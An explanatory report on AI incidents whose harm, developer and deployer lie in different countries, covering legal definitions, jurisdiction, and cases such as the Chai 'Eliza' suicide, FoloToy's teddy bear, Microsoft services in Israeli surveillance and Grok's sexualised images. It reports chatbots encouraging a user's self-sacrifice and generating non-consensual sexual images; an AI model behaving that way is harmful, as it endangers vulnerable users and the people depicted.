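# AI incidents in which the harm, the developer and the deployer are in different countries

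## What does it mean for an AI incident to be split between countries?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. Companies often build such systems in one country, sell them from another and have users almost everywhere, so the victim and the companies behind the system may be subject to different laws, regulators and courts. Someone then has to work out which country's rules applied, which authority may investigate and whether a court in the victim's country can act against a company with no presence there.

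### Incidents and hazards

The standard definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew them up after a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, in their wording, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

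- injury to people or harm to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The list includes psychological harm as harm to health, damage to a person's reputation as a breach of fundamental rights, and financial loss as harm to property. Harm from misuse also counts, whether or not the misuse is deliberate, as does harm from a system that has not been released. For example, a company that trains a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright before anyone uses the model.

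An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, which includes near misses. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the event is a hazard if the user spots the mistake in time and an incident if the user takes the dose and falls ill. Perset and Aranda call the gravest events, such as a death, "serious AI incidents", but they leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. The same event can therefore count as serious in one country but not in another.

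Nothing in these definitions depends on where anything happened. To place an incident on a map, one has to know which company did what.

### Developer, deployer and provider

In an invented case, a company in Toronto trains a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, and sells access to it over the internet. A company in Seoul builds a health-advice chatbot on that model, gives it a brand name and offers the app in Europe. A man in Lisbon asks the app how much of a medicine he can take, follows the answer and ends up in hospital.

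The Toronto company is the developer, the organisation that built or trained the model. The Seoul company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use or offers it to the people affected. Both terms have these meanings here except where a statute defines them differently, which happens often.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different word, "provider". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. By that definition, the Seoul company is the provider of the chatbot, and the Toronto company is the provider of the underlying model. A "deployer" is an organisation or person who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A Lisbon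 clinic that ran the app for its patients would therefore be a deployer, but the man using it on his phone at home is not.

Korean law gives the Seoul company another label. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which CSET translated as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), has been in force since 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim translates the relevant term as "AI deployer", meaning a person who provides products or services using AI that a developer has supplied. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls the same role an "AI-using business operator". The company is therefore a provider in Lisbon and a deployer at home, so a Portuguese official who writes to Seoul about "the deployer" may get an answer about the wrong party.

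Some definitions also specify a location. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Colorado's new law on automated decisions defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado who deploys a covered technology. That law replaces a broader 2024 act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

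A deployer can also become a developer by modifying a model. Suppose the Seoul company fine-tunes the Toronto model, that is, trains it further on medical texts. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, find two readings of the EU Act. On the stricter one, any fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a model, though only for the part it changed. On the reading they prefer, a company becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's risks, for instance by removing safety layers. A Californian bill proposed counting anyone who spent more than 10 million dollars on fine-tuning as a developer. This test is easy to apply, but it misses companies that make a model dangerous on a small budget. ZwillGen reports that in South Korea, "developing" includes modification that significantly affects performance, and a company that outsources the work may still be the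 developer if it controls the design closely enough.

So the answer to "in which country is the developer?" can depend on how much the second company changed, and on who is asking.

### The places that can matter

At least six places can bear on an incident. In the invented case the servers and the training site are added for illustration.

| Place | Invented case | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|
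| Where the victim was | Lisbon | The injury and the medical evidence are there |
| Where the user was | Lisbon | Some laws apply wherever people use a system's output |
| Where the deployer has its seat | Seoul | Korean authorities have direct power over the company |
| Where the developer has its seat | Toronto | Canadian authorities have direct power over the company that knows the model best |
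| Where the servers stand | Singapore | Records of the conversation may be there |
| Where the developer trained the model | Iceland | Claims about the training data may arise there |

The victim is often the user, but not always. If a man in Lisbon uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a woman in Brazil, he is the user and she is the victim, though she may never have used the product. The Korean act has separate terms for the two. In the English summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, a "user" receives the AI product or service, while an "affected person" is someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights it significantly affects.

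The location of servers matters less than one might expect. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise on its auction site, although the servers were in the United States and the service was aimed mainly at Americans. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) contrasts this ruling with the approach of American courts, which generally look for activity that targeted the place where the court sits. The EU AI Act extends European copyright rules to training that takes place outside Europe, which Hacker and colleagues call controversial because copyright law has traditionally applied only within a country's borders.

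A company can also be in more than one country. Oxman lists three countries that may each assert power over it: the one under whose law it was incorporated, the one where it has its seat and, for some purposes, the one where its controlling owners are. Large technology groups can involve even more countries because they set up separate companies for separate jobs. One may own the model, another run the app and a third sign the contracts with European customers. In the case over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, for example, the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) lists three defendants, in Palo Alto, Bastrop (Texas) and Dublin.

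Each of these companies is a separate legal person, and lawyers dispute how far a country may hold a foreign company to account for what its local affiliate did. A victim who sues the nearest company in the group may find that it neither trained the model nor ran the app.

Some laws add a local representative for foreign AI companies so that regulators have someone to contact. The EU Act provides for an authorised representative, a person or company inside the Union that accepts a written mandate to carry out a provider's duties there. According to CSET, South Korea also requires foreign AI companies operating in the country to name a Korean representative. The engineers and most of the money may still be abroad.

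### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a person or an event. International lawyers divide it into three kinds. Legislative (or "prescriptive") jurisdiction is the power to make rules. Judicial jurisdiction is the power to decide, usually in court, whether someone broke those rules and what the consequences are. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to impose those consequences by force, for example by seizing property. Oxman stresses that each needs its own kind of connection between the state and the case, so a country may have one power without another.

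The rules put Portugal in a strong position in the invented case. Article 2 of the EU Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the Union. Article 2 clearly covers the Seoul company. Whether it covers the Toronto company is less certain, and may depend on whether that company has also placed its model on the Union market.

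Such long-range rules have a basis in the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a state may try and punish a person whose conduct outside its territory causes injury inside it, a principle lawyers call the effects doctrine. Ryngaert (2019), in *Jurisdiction*, describes the judgment as a high point of state freedom, because the court presumed that states may legislate unless some rule forbids it. Oxman thinks it unclear whether that presumption holds, and says that a state must in any event show a sufficient link between itself and the matter.

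Two of his qualifications bear on AI. The effects in *Lotus* were physical, but most of the controversy since then has concerned economic harm and the spread of information, which can affect many countries at once. A chatbot's false statement about a man in Lisbon, which anyone in the world can read, is therefore a harder case than his poisoning there. The court also did not discuss criminal jurisdiction over a person who neither knew nor should have known that his acts would have effects in that country. A developer that sells access to thousands of app makers may well argue that it did not know its model was giving medical advice in Portugal.

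In a civil case, a court in one country may apply another country's law, so a Portuguese judge could in principle decide the man's claim under Korean law. Several countries may also have the power to legislate on the same event or to judge it.

Enforcement is different because a state may not send its agents to arrest a person, restrain property or perform any other governmental act in another state's territory without that state's consent. Portuguese inspectors cannot enter the office in Seoul without Korea's consent, and a Portuguese bailiff cannot seize money from a bank account in Toronto without Canada's. If neither company has staff or assets in Portugal, the country can have a valid law and a valid judgment but no one and nothing within its borders to enforce them against. It must ask Korea or Canada for help, or find some other form of pressure. Hacker and colleagues consider this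 the normal position of small states: international law lets them make rules for foreign AI companies, but they can usually reach neither the people responsible nor the assets.

### Two countries or three

In a three-country incident, the developer, the deployer and the harm are each in a different country. Server and training locations do not count toward the three. The invented case qualifies, with its parts in Canada, South Korea and Portugal.

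Small changes would make it a two-country incident. If the Toronto company offered its own chatbot directly to people in Portugal, it would be both developer and deployer. The Portuguese authorities would then deal with a single foreign company, which could not blame another for the faulty answer. If a Lisbon company had built the app on the Toronto model, the deployer would be in the victim's country, where the authorities could inspect its offices, fine it and collect the fine. More rarely, a Portuguese developer supplies the model and the app maker is abroad, out of the authorities' reach.

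Whether the deployer is in the country where the harm occurs makes the biggest practical difference. Hacker and colleagues argue that countries which mostly use other people's models, which they call "deployer states", can secure some compliance by enforcing their law against deployers at home instead of pursuing developers abroad. They count perhaps two to four genuine "developer states" and class most of the world as deployer states. Their advice is sensible when there is a local deployer, but it fails in a three-country incident because the country where the harm occurs has no deployer at home to act against.

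The number of countries involved is sometimes unclear. If the Seoul company sold the app through a subsidiary in Lisbon, the deployer could be the subsidiary, which would make two countries, or the parent that runs the service, which would make three. Both descriptions would be fair, and the choice would depend largely on what the subsidiary did.

### Who holds the evidence

The hospital in Lisbon has the man's blood tests, and he has the chatbot's answer on his phone. These show what happened to him but little about why. The Seoul company has the instructions it gave the model, its safety filter settings and its record of other complaints. The Toronto company knows what it trained the model on, how it tested the model and which errors it had already seen. If the model were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run them, the Toronto company might have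 no record of the conversation, and an investigation would depend on what the Seoul company had kept.

Oweke writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that governments often have "limited insight and influence" over how the systems deployed in their countries are developed. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) similarly note in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that policymakers may want details of an incident's causes from "specific actors with privileged access".

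Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a company that takes over an AI system and becomes the provider of a high-risk one can call on the original provider for help. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. It is owed only to the other company, so it does not give the man in Lisbon a right to see the documentation.

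A Portuguese court could order the foreign companies to produce their records. Oxman reports that other governments have protested that such orders violated their sovereignty. A company with nothing to lose in Portugal may also not reply.

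## Which documented incidents involved three or more countries?

Few well-documented incidents have the harm, the developer and the deployer in three different countries. The closest fit is the Israeli military's reported use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services to process Palestinians' phone calls. The supplier is American, the user is Israeli, and the alleged harm is in Gaza and the West Bank. Two other widely reported cases involve only two countries. In one, a Belgian man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an American app. In the other, American testers found that a Singapore company's teddy bear, which ran on an American model, talked about sex and explained how to light matches.

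### The death of a Chai user in Belgium

In early 2023, a Belgian health researcher in his thirties with two young children killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot named Eliza. His widow told the Belgian newspaper La Libre that he had become obsessed with climate change, withdrawn from his family and placed all his hopes in technology (*Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be*, 2023). The newspaper changed the couple's names.

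The newspaper's journalists read the conversations and found that the chatbot almost never contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. When he spoke of sacrificing himself, it did nothing to dissuade him. His widow is convinced that he would be alive without it, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally thought the same. He had been through a difficult period a year earlier, before he found the app, and his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department. The claim that the chatbot caused his death rests on the chat logs and the judgement of people who knew him, not on a court's finding.

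The app, Chai, lets users design their own chatbots. A user gives the character a name, a description, an opening message and some facts to remember, and can then share it with everyone else on the platform. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reported that the default character is called Eliza, but that searching for the name also brought up several user-made characters. If the Belgian man was talking to one of those, its creator, who could have been in any country, also influenced what it told him.

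Chai Research Corp., the company behind the app, built its language model on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the group EleutherAI. Chai fine-tuned GPT-J over several rounds, partly by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had made it "more emotional, fun and engaging". By that account, Chai was a developer as well as the deployer.

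The best evidence on location is *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), a complaint to the Belgian data protection authority. It gives the company's registered office as Newark, California, and describes both Chai and EleutherAI as based in the United States. The harm occurred in Belgium, so the incident involved two countries. Chai had moved to California from Cambridge, England, only in 2022. If the man had used the app before the move, the incident would have involved three countries, with an American model, a British deployer and a Belgian victim.

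Accounts differ even on the victim's country. The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) describes the man as Dutch. La Libre calls him Belgian and is the better source, because its reporter spent two hours with his widow. The classification depends on where he was when he was harmed, not on his nationality, but a researcher who used only the Post article could easily place the death in the Netherlands.

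Within days of the news, Chai added a feature that shows helpful text, such as a suicide hotline, when a conversation turns to suicide. When Vice's journalists tested the app, it still gave them harmful information on request. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, called the death "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

The April 2023 complaint relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company with a main establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the member state where that establishment is located, known as its lead authority. Chai had no establishment in the EU, so Dewitte and De Ketelaere argued that the Belgian authority could take the case without waiting for a regulator in another member state. The lack of an establishment made it simpler to open a case, but it also left the authority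 with no European office to visit.

The complainants had more trouble deciding which American company was responsible for the users' data. They offered the authority three possible readings:

- Chai is responsible, and EleutherAI merely processes data on its behalf.
- The two are jointly responsible, because the service needs both the app and the model.
- EleutherAI is responsible for using conversations to improve GPT-J, and Chai for using them to run the app.

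Rialan's account supports the reading that Chai was responsible. The other two readings depend largely on EleutherAI having received users' conversations, which the developer of an open-weight model gets only if the company running the model sends them. Dewitte and De Ketelaere could not check whether this had happened because the app's code was not public. They asked the authority to find out, and complained that users "do not know where to turn".

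Dewitte also filed a consumer protection complaint with De Ketelaere at the Belgian economy ministry. Dewitte explains in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that they singled out Chai because it rewarded outside creators for keeping users engaged rather than for keeping them safe. According to The Washington Post, the Belgian authorities opened an investigation in July 2024, fifteen months after the data protection complaint.

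On 17 November 2026 the Belgian data protection authority announced, in *L’APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, that it had reprimanded a company whose app lets people create personalised chatbots. The authority did not name the company, but the description fits the complaint against Chai, so the decision may be the result of that complaint. It found that the company could train its model on ordinary conversations without asking for consent, but needed explicit consent for sensitive ones, such as those about health or religion, and had not obtained it. If the company does not comply within four months, it must pay 1,000 euros a day for each breach, or 2,000 euros a day in total. The announcement does not mention a death. If the company is Chai, the formal outcome after more than three and a half years is an order about training data and transparency.

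American politicians had more direct power over the company. In April 2025, US senators wrote to Chai's chief executive in Palo Alto to ask what the company was doing to protect minors. The letter, published by Senator Padilla's office (2025), cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The Washington Post had reported such a death in Florida, involving Chai's competitor Character.AI.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

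Kumma is a plush bear with a speaker inside. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold it on its website for $99 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate the bear's side of the conversation. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published the results of its tests of the bear. Walker's *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, in The New York Times, reported that the bear sometimes talked about matches, knives and sex. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* adds that it discussed sexual fetishes and how to light a match.

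The people who heard this were adult testers. Under the OECD's definitions the case is a hazard, because a child could plausibly have been harmed but the tests hurt no one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports run by volunteers and researchers, might well classify it as an incident. That database counts any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

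The Kumma toy bear case involves two countries, with the deployer in Singapore and the developer and testers in the United States. This arrangement is unusual because an American family with the bear is in the same country as the developer and only the seller is abroad, whereas victims of foreign AI products often have the developer abroad, as the man in Belgium did. It would have been a three-country incident if the bear had taught a child in Canada to light a match and the child had been burned.

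FoloToy and OpenAI both acted quickly. Larry Wang, FoloToy's chief executive, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and all its other AI toys and was carrying out a safety audit. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," its spokesperson told NPR, in a story OPB carried as *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). OpenAI uses "developer" for the company that built a product on its model, which this report calls the deployer. Someone filling in an incident form from that statement could enter Singapore as the developer's country and leave out OpenAI.

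OpenAI could stop the bear from using its model without jurisdiction over a company in Singapore, because it controlled the service. Suspending one customer cut off the toy's access in every country where it had been sold. EleutherAI could not have done this to Chai, because Chai had its own copy of GPT-J. A developer's power to intervene after an incident abroad therefore depends heavily on whether it sells access to a model or lets people download it.

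### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to compile, transcribe and translate Palestinians' phone calls, texts and audio messages. The military then cross-checked the results with its own AI targeting systems to find places to attack. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide* recounts the report, which was based on internal Microsoft information.

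In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit had recorded civilians' phone calls on a mass scale in the West Bank and Gaza and was storing the recordings on Azure. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the files behind that report suggested that by July the servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, roughly 200 million hours of audio. Servers in Ireland held a smaller share.

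Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September 2025 its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of the Guardian's reporting" and had disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The unit was Unit 8200, an intelligence unit of the Israeli military. The Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, went further and said the review had determined that Microsoft's AI and cloud products were helping the military carry out mass surveillance. Smith's wording is the safer guide to what the company conceded.

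The number of countries involved depends on the system. For the transcription and translation services, Microsoft is the developer, the Israeli military is the deployer, and the people under surveillance are in Gaza and the West Bank. That makes three countries if the Palestinian territories are counted as a country. The military built the targeting systems itself, so Israel is both developer and deployer, and only two places are involved. Storing audio files on a rented server need not involve AI, so if the military had used Azure only for storage, the case would hardly count as an AI incident.

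The evidence also differs between the alleged harms. Microsoft's own review gives some support to the allegation of mass surveillance of civilians, which would fit the OECD's category of human rights violations if it happened as reported. The far graver allegation, that translated phone calls helped the military choose targets for attack, rests on internal information that the Associated Press saw.

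The servers were in two more countries, separate from those of the harm, the developer and the deployer. The Netherlands briefly had the recordings on its territory, which no Palestinian authority did. According to The Guardian's sources, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the newspaper's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment.

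Microsoft, like OpenAI, could act against a foreign customer by switching off a service. This power is limited because a customer with money and technical staff can look for another supplier, as the reported plan to move to Amazon shows. Civil society groups considered the suspension too little. According to Computer Weekly, they wrote to Microsoft that the suspension was "long overdue" and pointed to the company's possible complicity in human rights abuses.

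### Where the other known cases fall

In most cross-border cases that have led to action by a regulator, one American company builds a product and offers it directly to people in Europe, so there are only two countries involved and one company to pursue. Italy has been especially active. In July 2026 its data protection authority fined Character Technologies, the operator of Character.AI, 158,000 euros for poor safeguards for minors, weak age checks and late compliance with European privacy rules. *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026) describes the decision in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports from around the world.

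The same authority had banned the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and ChatGPT the following month. It lifted the ChatGPT ban after OpenAI promised more privacy controls. Dewitte thinks neither decision led to fundamental change, and he considers the new age checks superficial. Luka, the company behind Replika, later restored erotic role-play as a paid feature. According to The Washington Post, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old to nine years in prison for threatening to assassinate the queen, and a Replika chatbot had encouraged him.

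Clearview AI, an American company, trained facial recognition software on photographs from millions of websites. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each took action against it, as Dewitte and De Ketelaere note in their complaint. Although the harm reached several countries, each case involved only two: the authority's own country, where the affected people were, and the United States, where the company was. The sexual images made with Grok and the lawsuit in Kenya over Meta's part in violence in Ethiopia also each involve a single corporate group that built and ran its own system. The operators of apps that "undress" people in photographs often hide where they are, so the countries involved are often unclear.

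| Case | Harm or risk | Developer | Deployer | Countries | Earliest reported intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone surveillance with Microsoft services | Gaza and West Bank (alleged) | Microsoft, United States | Israeli military, Israel | Three | Microsoft disabled some services, September 2025 |
| Eliza chatbot on Chai | Belgium | EleutherAI and Chai, United States | Chai, United States | Two | Belgian investigation, July 2024 |
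| Kumma teddy bear | United States (hazard only) | OpenAI, United States | FoloToy, Singapore | Two | OpenAI suspended FoloToy, November 2025 |
| Character.AI | Italy | Character Technologies, United States | The same company | Two | Italian fine, July 2026 |
| Replika | Italy | Luka, United States | The same company | Two | Italian ban, February 2023 |
| ChatGPT | Italy | OpenAI, United States | The same company | Two | Italian ban, March 2023 |
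| Clearview AI | France | Clearview AI, United States | None needed, as the breach lay in collecting photographs | Two | French decision, November 2021 |

Every developer in the table is American. Deployers are likely to come from a wider range of countries in the future, which would make three-country incidents more common. The Washington Post found that some popular companion apps have Chinese owners, and that little-known companies in Cyprus, Hong Kong and the United States offer others.

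### Why nobody can say how common this is

Counting three-country incidents requires the locations of the developer, the deployer and the people harmed in each case, and the main public databases do not record these in a usable form. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection. The AI Incident Database has fields for the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but none for the country. AIAAIC has a country field, defined as an incident's "geographic origin and/or primary extent". An entry marked "United States" may mean that an American company made the system, that Americans were harmed, or both.

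Looking up where each company is based and finding the victims through news reports can easily lead to errors, as the Chai case shows. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) correctly names GPT-J as the underlying model. But the entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident calls Eliza a "ChatGPT-based chatbot", which would make OpenAI the developer. La Libre's original article made a similar mistake. The error doesn't change the number of countries here because both models come from the United States, but it would if one of them were Chinese or French.

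Existing counts don't show how many countries were involved in each incident. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) sorted 150 incidents from the AI Incident Database by location. The United States, China and the United Kingdom together had 89, all other countries combined had 21, and the remaining 40 went into a "global" category for events that occur across the world. That category can't be used to count three-country incidents, because it could also include an American product that malfunctions worldwide.

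More recent work has not filled the gap. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses the same database by the groups harmed and by developer and deployer, and warns that its figures do not represent AI harm in general. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. It records neither the country nor the identity of the provider and deployer. It also cautions that one product can generate many entries and that the databases may list related events separately, so even perfect location data would give a count of reports, not separate failures.

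### What English-language news leaves out

All three databases depend mostly on English-language reporting. The OECD monitor starts from clusters of articles that a news intelligence platform supplies, and the AI Incident Database gathers articles that people submit. The seven most active submitters account for more than 70% of the AI Incident Database's incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

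The Belgian death might never have reached the researchers who count incidents if the family had kept silent or the newspaper report had stayed in French. The widow's father wrote to an AI expert he had seen on Flemish television, and she put the family in touch with the newspaper La Libre. La Libre published the story in French, and Vice picked it up in English. The AI Incident Database now holds both articles, with La Libre's in a rough translation.

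This probably skews the sample in two ways. Harm in English-speaking countries is easier to find, and because many large developers are American, the victim and the developer in those incidents are more likely to be in the same country. Incidents elsewhere are more likely to be reported in English if they involve a famous American company. If a lender in one African country used a Chinese credit model and wrongly refused loans to customers in another, the incident would involve three countries, but English-language newspapers might not cover it because their readers would not be familiar with the victims or the companies. The heavy American presence in the table above may therefore reflect which incidents get reported as much as who causes harm.

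Slow harms are hard to find in any language because, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out, growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A weekly total like this can't show which countries the users were in unless the company breaks it down by country, whereas a newspaper story about one user can.

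Some cross-border cases are also deliberately concealed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes a group of incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and concludes that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and independent media auditors uncovered it.

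## Which regulators can act, and which did in the Grok image case?

A regulator can act against a foreign company only if a law connects that company to the regulator's country, usually because the company has users or causes harm there, has an office there, or built the AI system there. Regulators relied on all of these connections in early 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X. Within two months, at least ten authorities had opened cases, issued warnings or blocked the chatbot. The European Commission's case was still pending in December. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, last reported in October that its case was still open.

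### Users or harm in the country

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to online services with links to the UK, wherever the company is based. A service has such a link if a significant number of people in the UK use it or if the UK is one of its target markets. It also has one if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. This last test puts the effects doctrine into statute, so a company with no UK office, staff or advertising can fall under the Act because of the risk its service poses to people there.

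The Act is much narrower in the types of service it covers, which are mainly services where users share content with each other, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. In the Grok case, this limit caused more problems than geography did.

The GDPR can apply to a foreign company in two ways, both set out in Article 3. A company with an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary or a branch, must follow the law whenever it uses personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, regardless of where the computers are or where the people whose data it uses live. A company without an establishment in the EU must follow the law if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. The UK kept equivalent rules after it left the EU.

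The GDPR's rule for companies without an establishment in the EU may not protect a victim who is not the user. Suppose a man in Texas uploads a photograph of a woman in Portugal to an American image generator that has no European office. The company does not offer her its service or monitor her, so it could argue that the GDPR does not apply. If the company had a subsidiary in Dublin and handled the picture as part of that subsidiary's business, the GDPR would protect her, and it would also protect a victim in Brazil.

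The EU AI Act also applies to foreign companies, but its current text excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act would therefore give Dutch or Irish regulators no power over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's services, even though the recordings were on servers in their countries.

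### An office in the country

A foreign company's European subsidiary gives regulators someone to question and fine. Its location can also determine which regulator is the lead authority under the GDPR. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other affected countries, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. In an emergency, another authority may impose measures on its own territory without waiting for this process, but for no more than three months.

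The company deals with one regulator instead of more than two dozen, and victims can complain to their own country's authority. But everyone then depends on how quickly the lead authority acts. For American technology companies, this is often Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because many have their European headquarters in Dublin.

In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a company's European headquarters, in Dublin for example, counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If a parent company in California makes those decisions, there is no lead authority and each national authority may act on its own. The same applies when a company has no European office, as the complainants argued in the Belgian case against Chai.

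### The developer's home country

Authorities in the developer's home country have the strongest practical position because they don't need another state's consent to search the developer's offices or seize its money.

Regulators have less reason to help people abroad. A state attorney general in the United States typically sues under a consumer protection statute on behalf of that state's residents. Such a case can help foreign victims if the company changes the product everywhere, but they have no say in the proceedings and probably receive no money.

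### Representatives for companies without an office

Under the EU AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before placing a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years, gives it to regulators on request and cooperates with their investigations. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the authorities.

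Many products fall outside this duty. A foreign company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model doesn't need a representative unless the chatbot is high-risk. Developers of open-source models are also exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, as defined in the Act.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is stricter. A platform with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative, whom regulators can hold liable for the platform's breaches.

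South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign AI company with no address or office there must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of three thresholds:

- total annual revenue of 1 trillion won, roughly 700 million dollars;
- annual revenue of 10 billion won from AI services;
- an average of one million users a day in Korea.

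If the representative breaks the Act while carrying out these duties, Korean law treats the foreign company as the offender. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), which is trivial for a company of that size.

A small foreign company whose chatbot is dangerous but not officially high-risk can be exempt from both the European and Korean duties, because the European duty depends on the kind of product and the Korean duty depends on the size of the company.

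### What people did with Grok

xAI, a Californian company, built Grok. It has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence and is a subsidiary of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). X, which Musk also controls, built the chatbot into its platform. A user could ask Grok in a public reply to undress the person in someone else's photograph, and the result would appear on X for anyone to see. Grok also had its own app and website. X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), in Dublin, ran the platform for users in the UK and the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

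For a victim in Britain, the incident spans three countries if Musk's companies are counted separately, because the developer is based in the United States and the deployer in Ireland. It spans two if they are treated as a single American group. For a victim in Ireland, it spans two countries either way. Regulators had to distinguish between the companies because their laws gave them power over some and not others.

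The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the eleven days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and used an AI tool to help sort them. Roughly two in three counted as sexualised, and the group applied this share to the total. It used the same method to estimate that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

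The 3 million includes realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not examine what users had asked for. Some of the pictures may therefore show people who agreed, or people who do not exist, so the figure is not a count of victims or of images made without consent. The estimate for children is based on only about a hundred images in the sample. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, states it as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which is firmer than the method allows. Even half the estimated totals would be a very large number of images for eleven days.

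X first limited the image tool to paying users on 9 January. In mid-January it announced further measures under pressure from European regulators, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. These were supposed to stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. A Commission official told reporters that the measures had not convinced the Commission.

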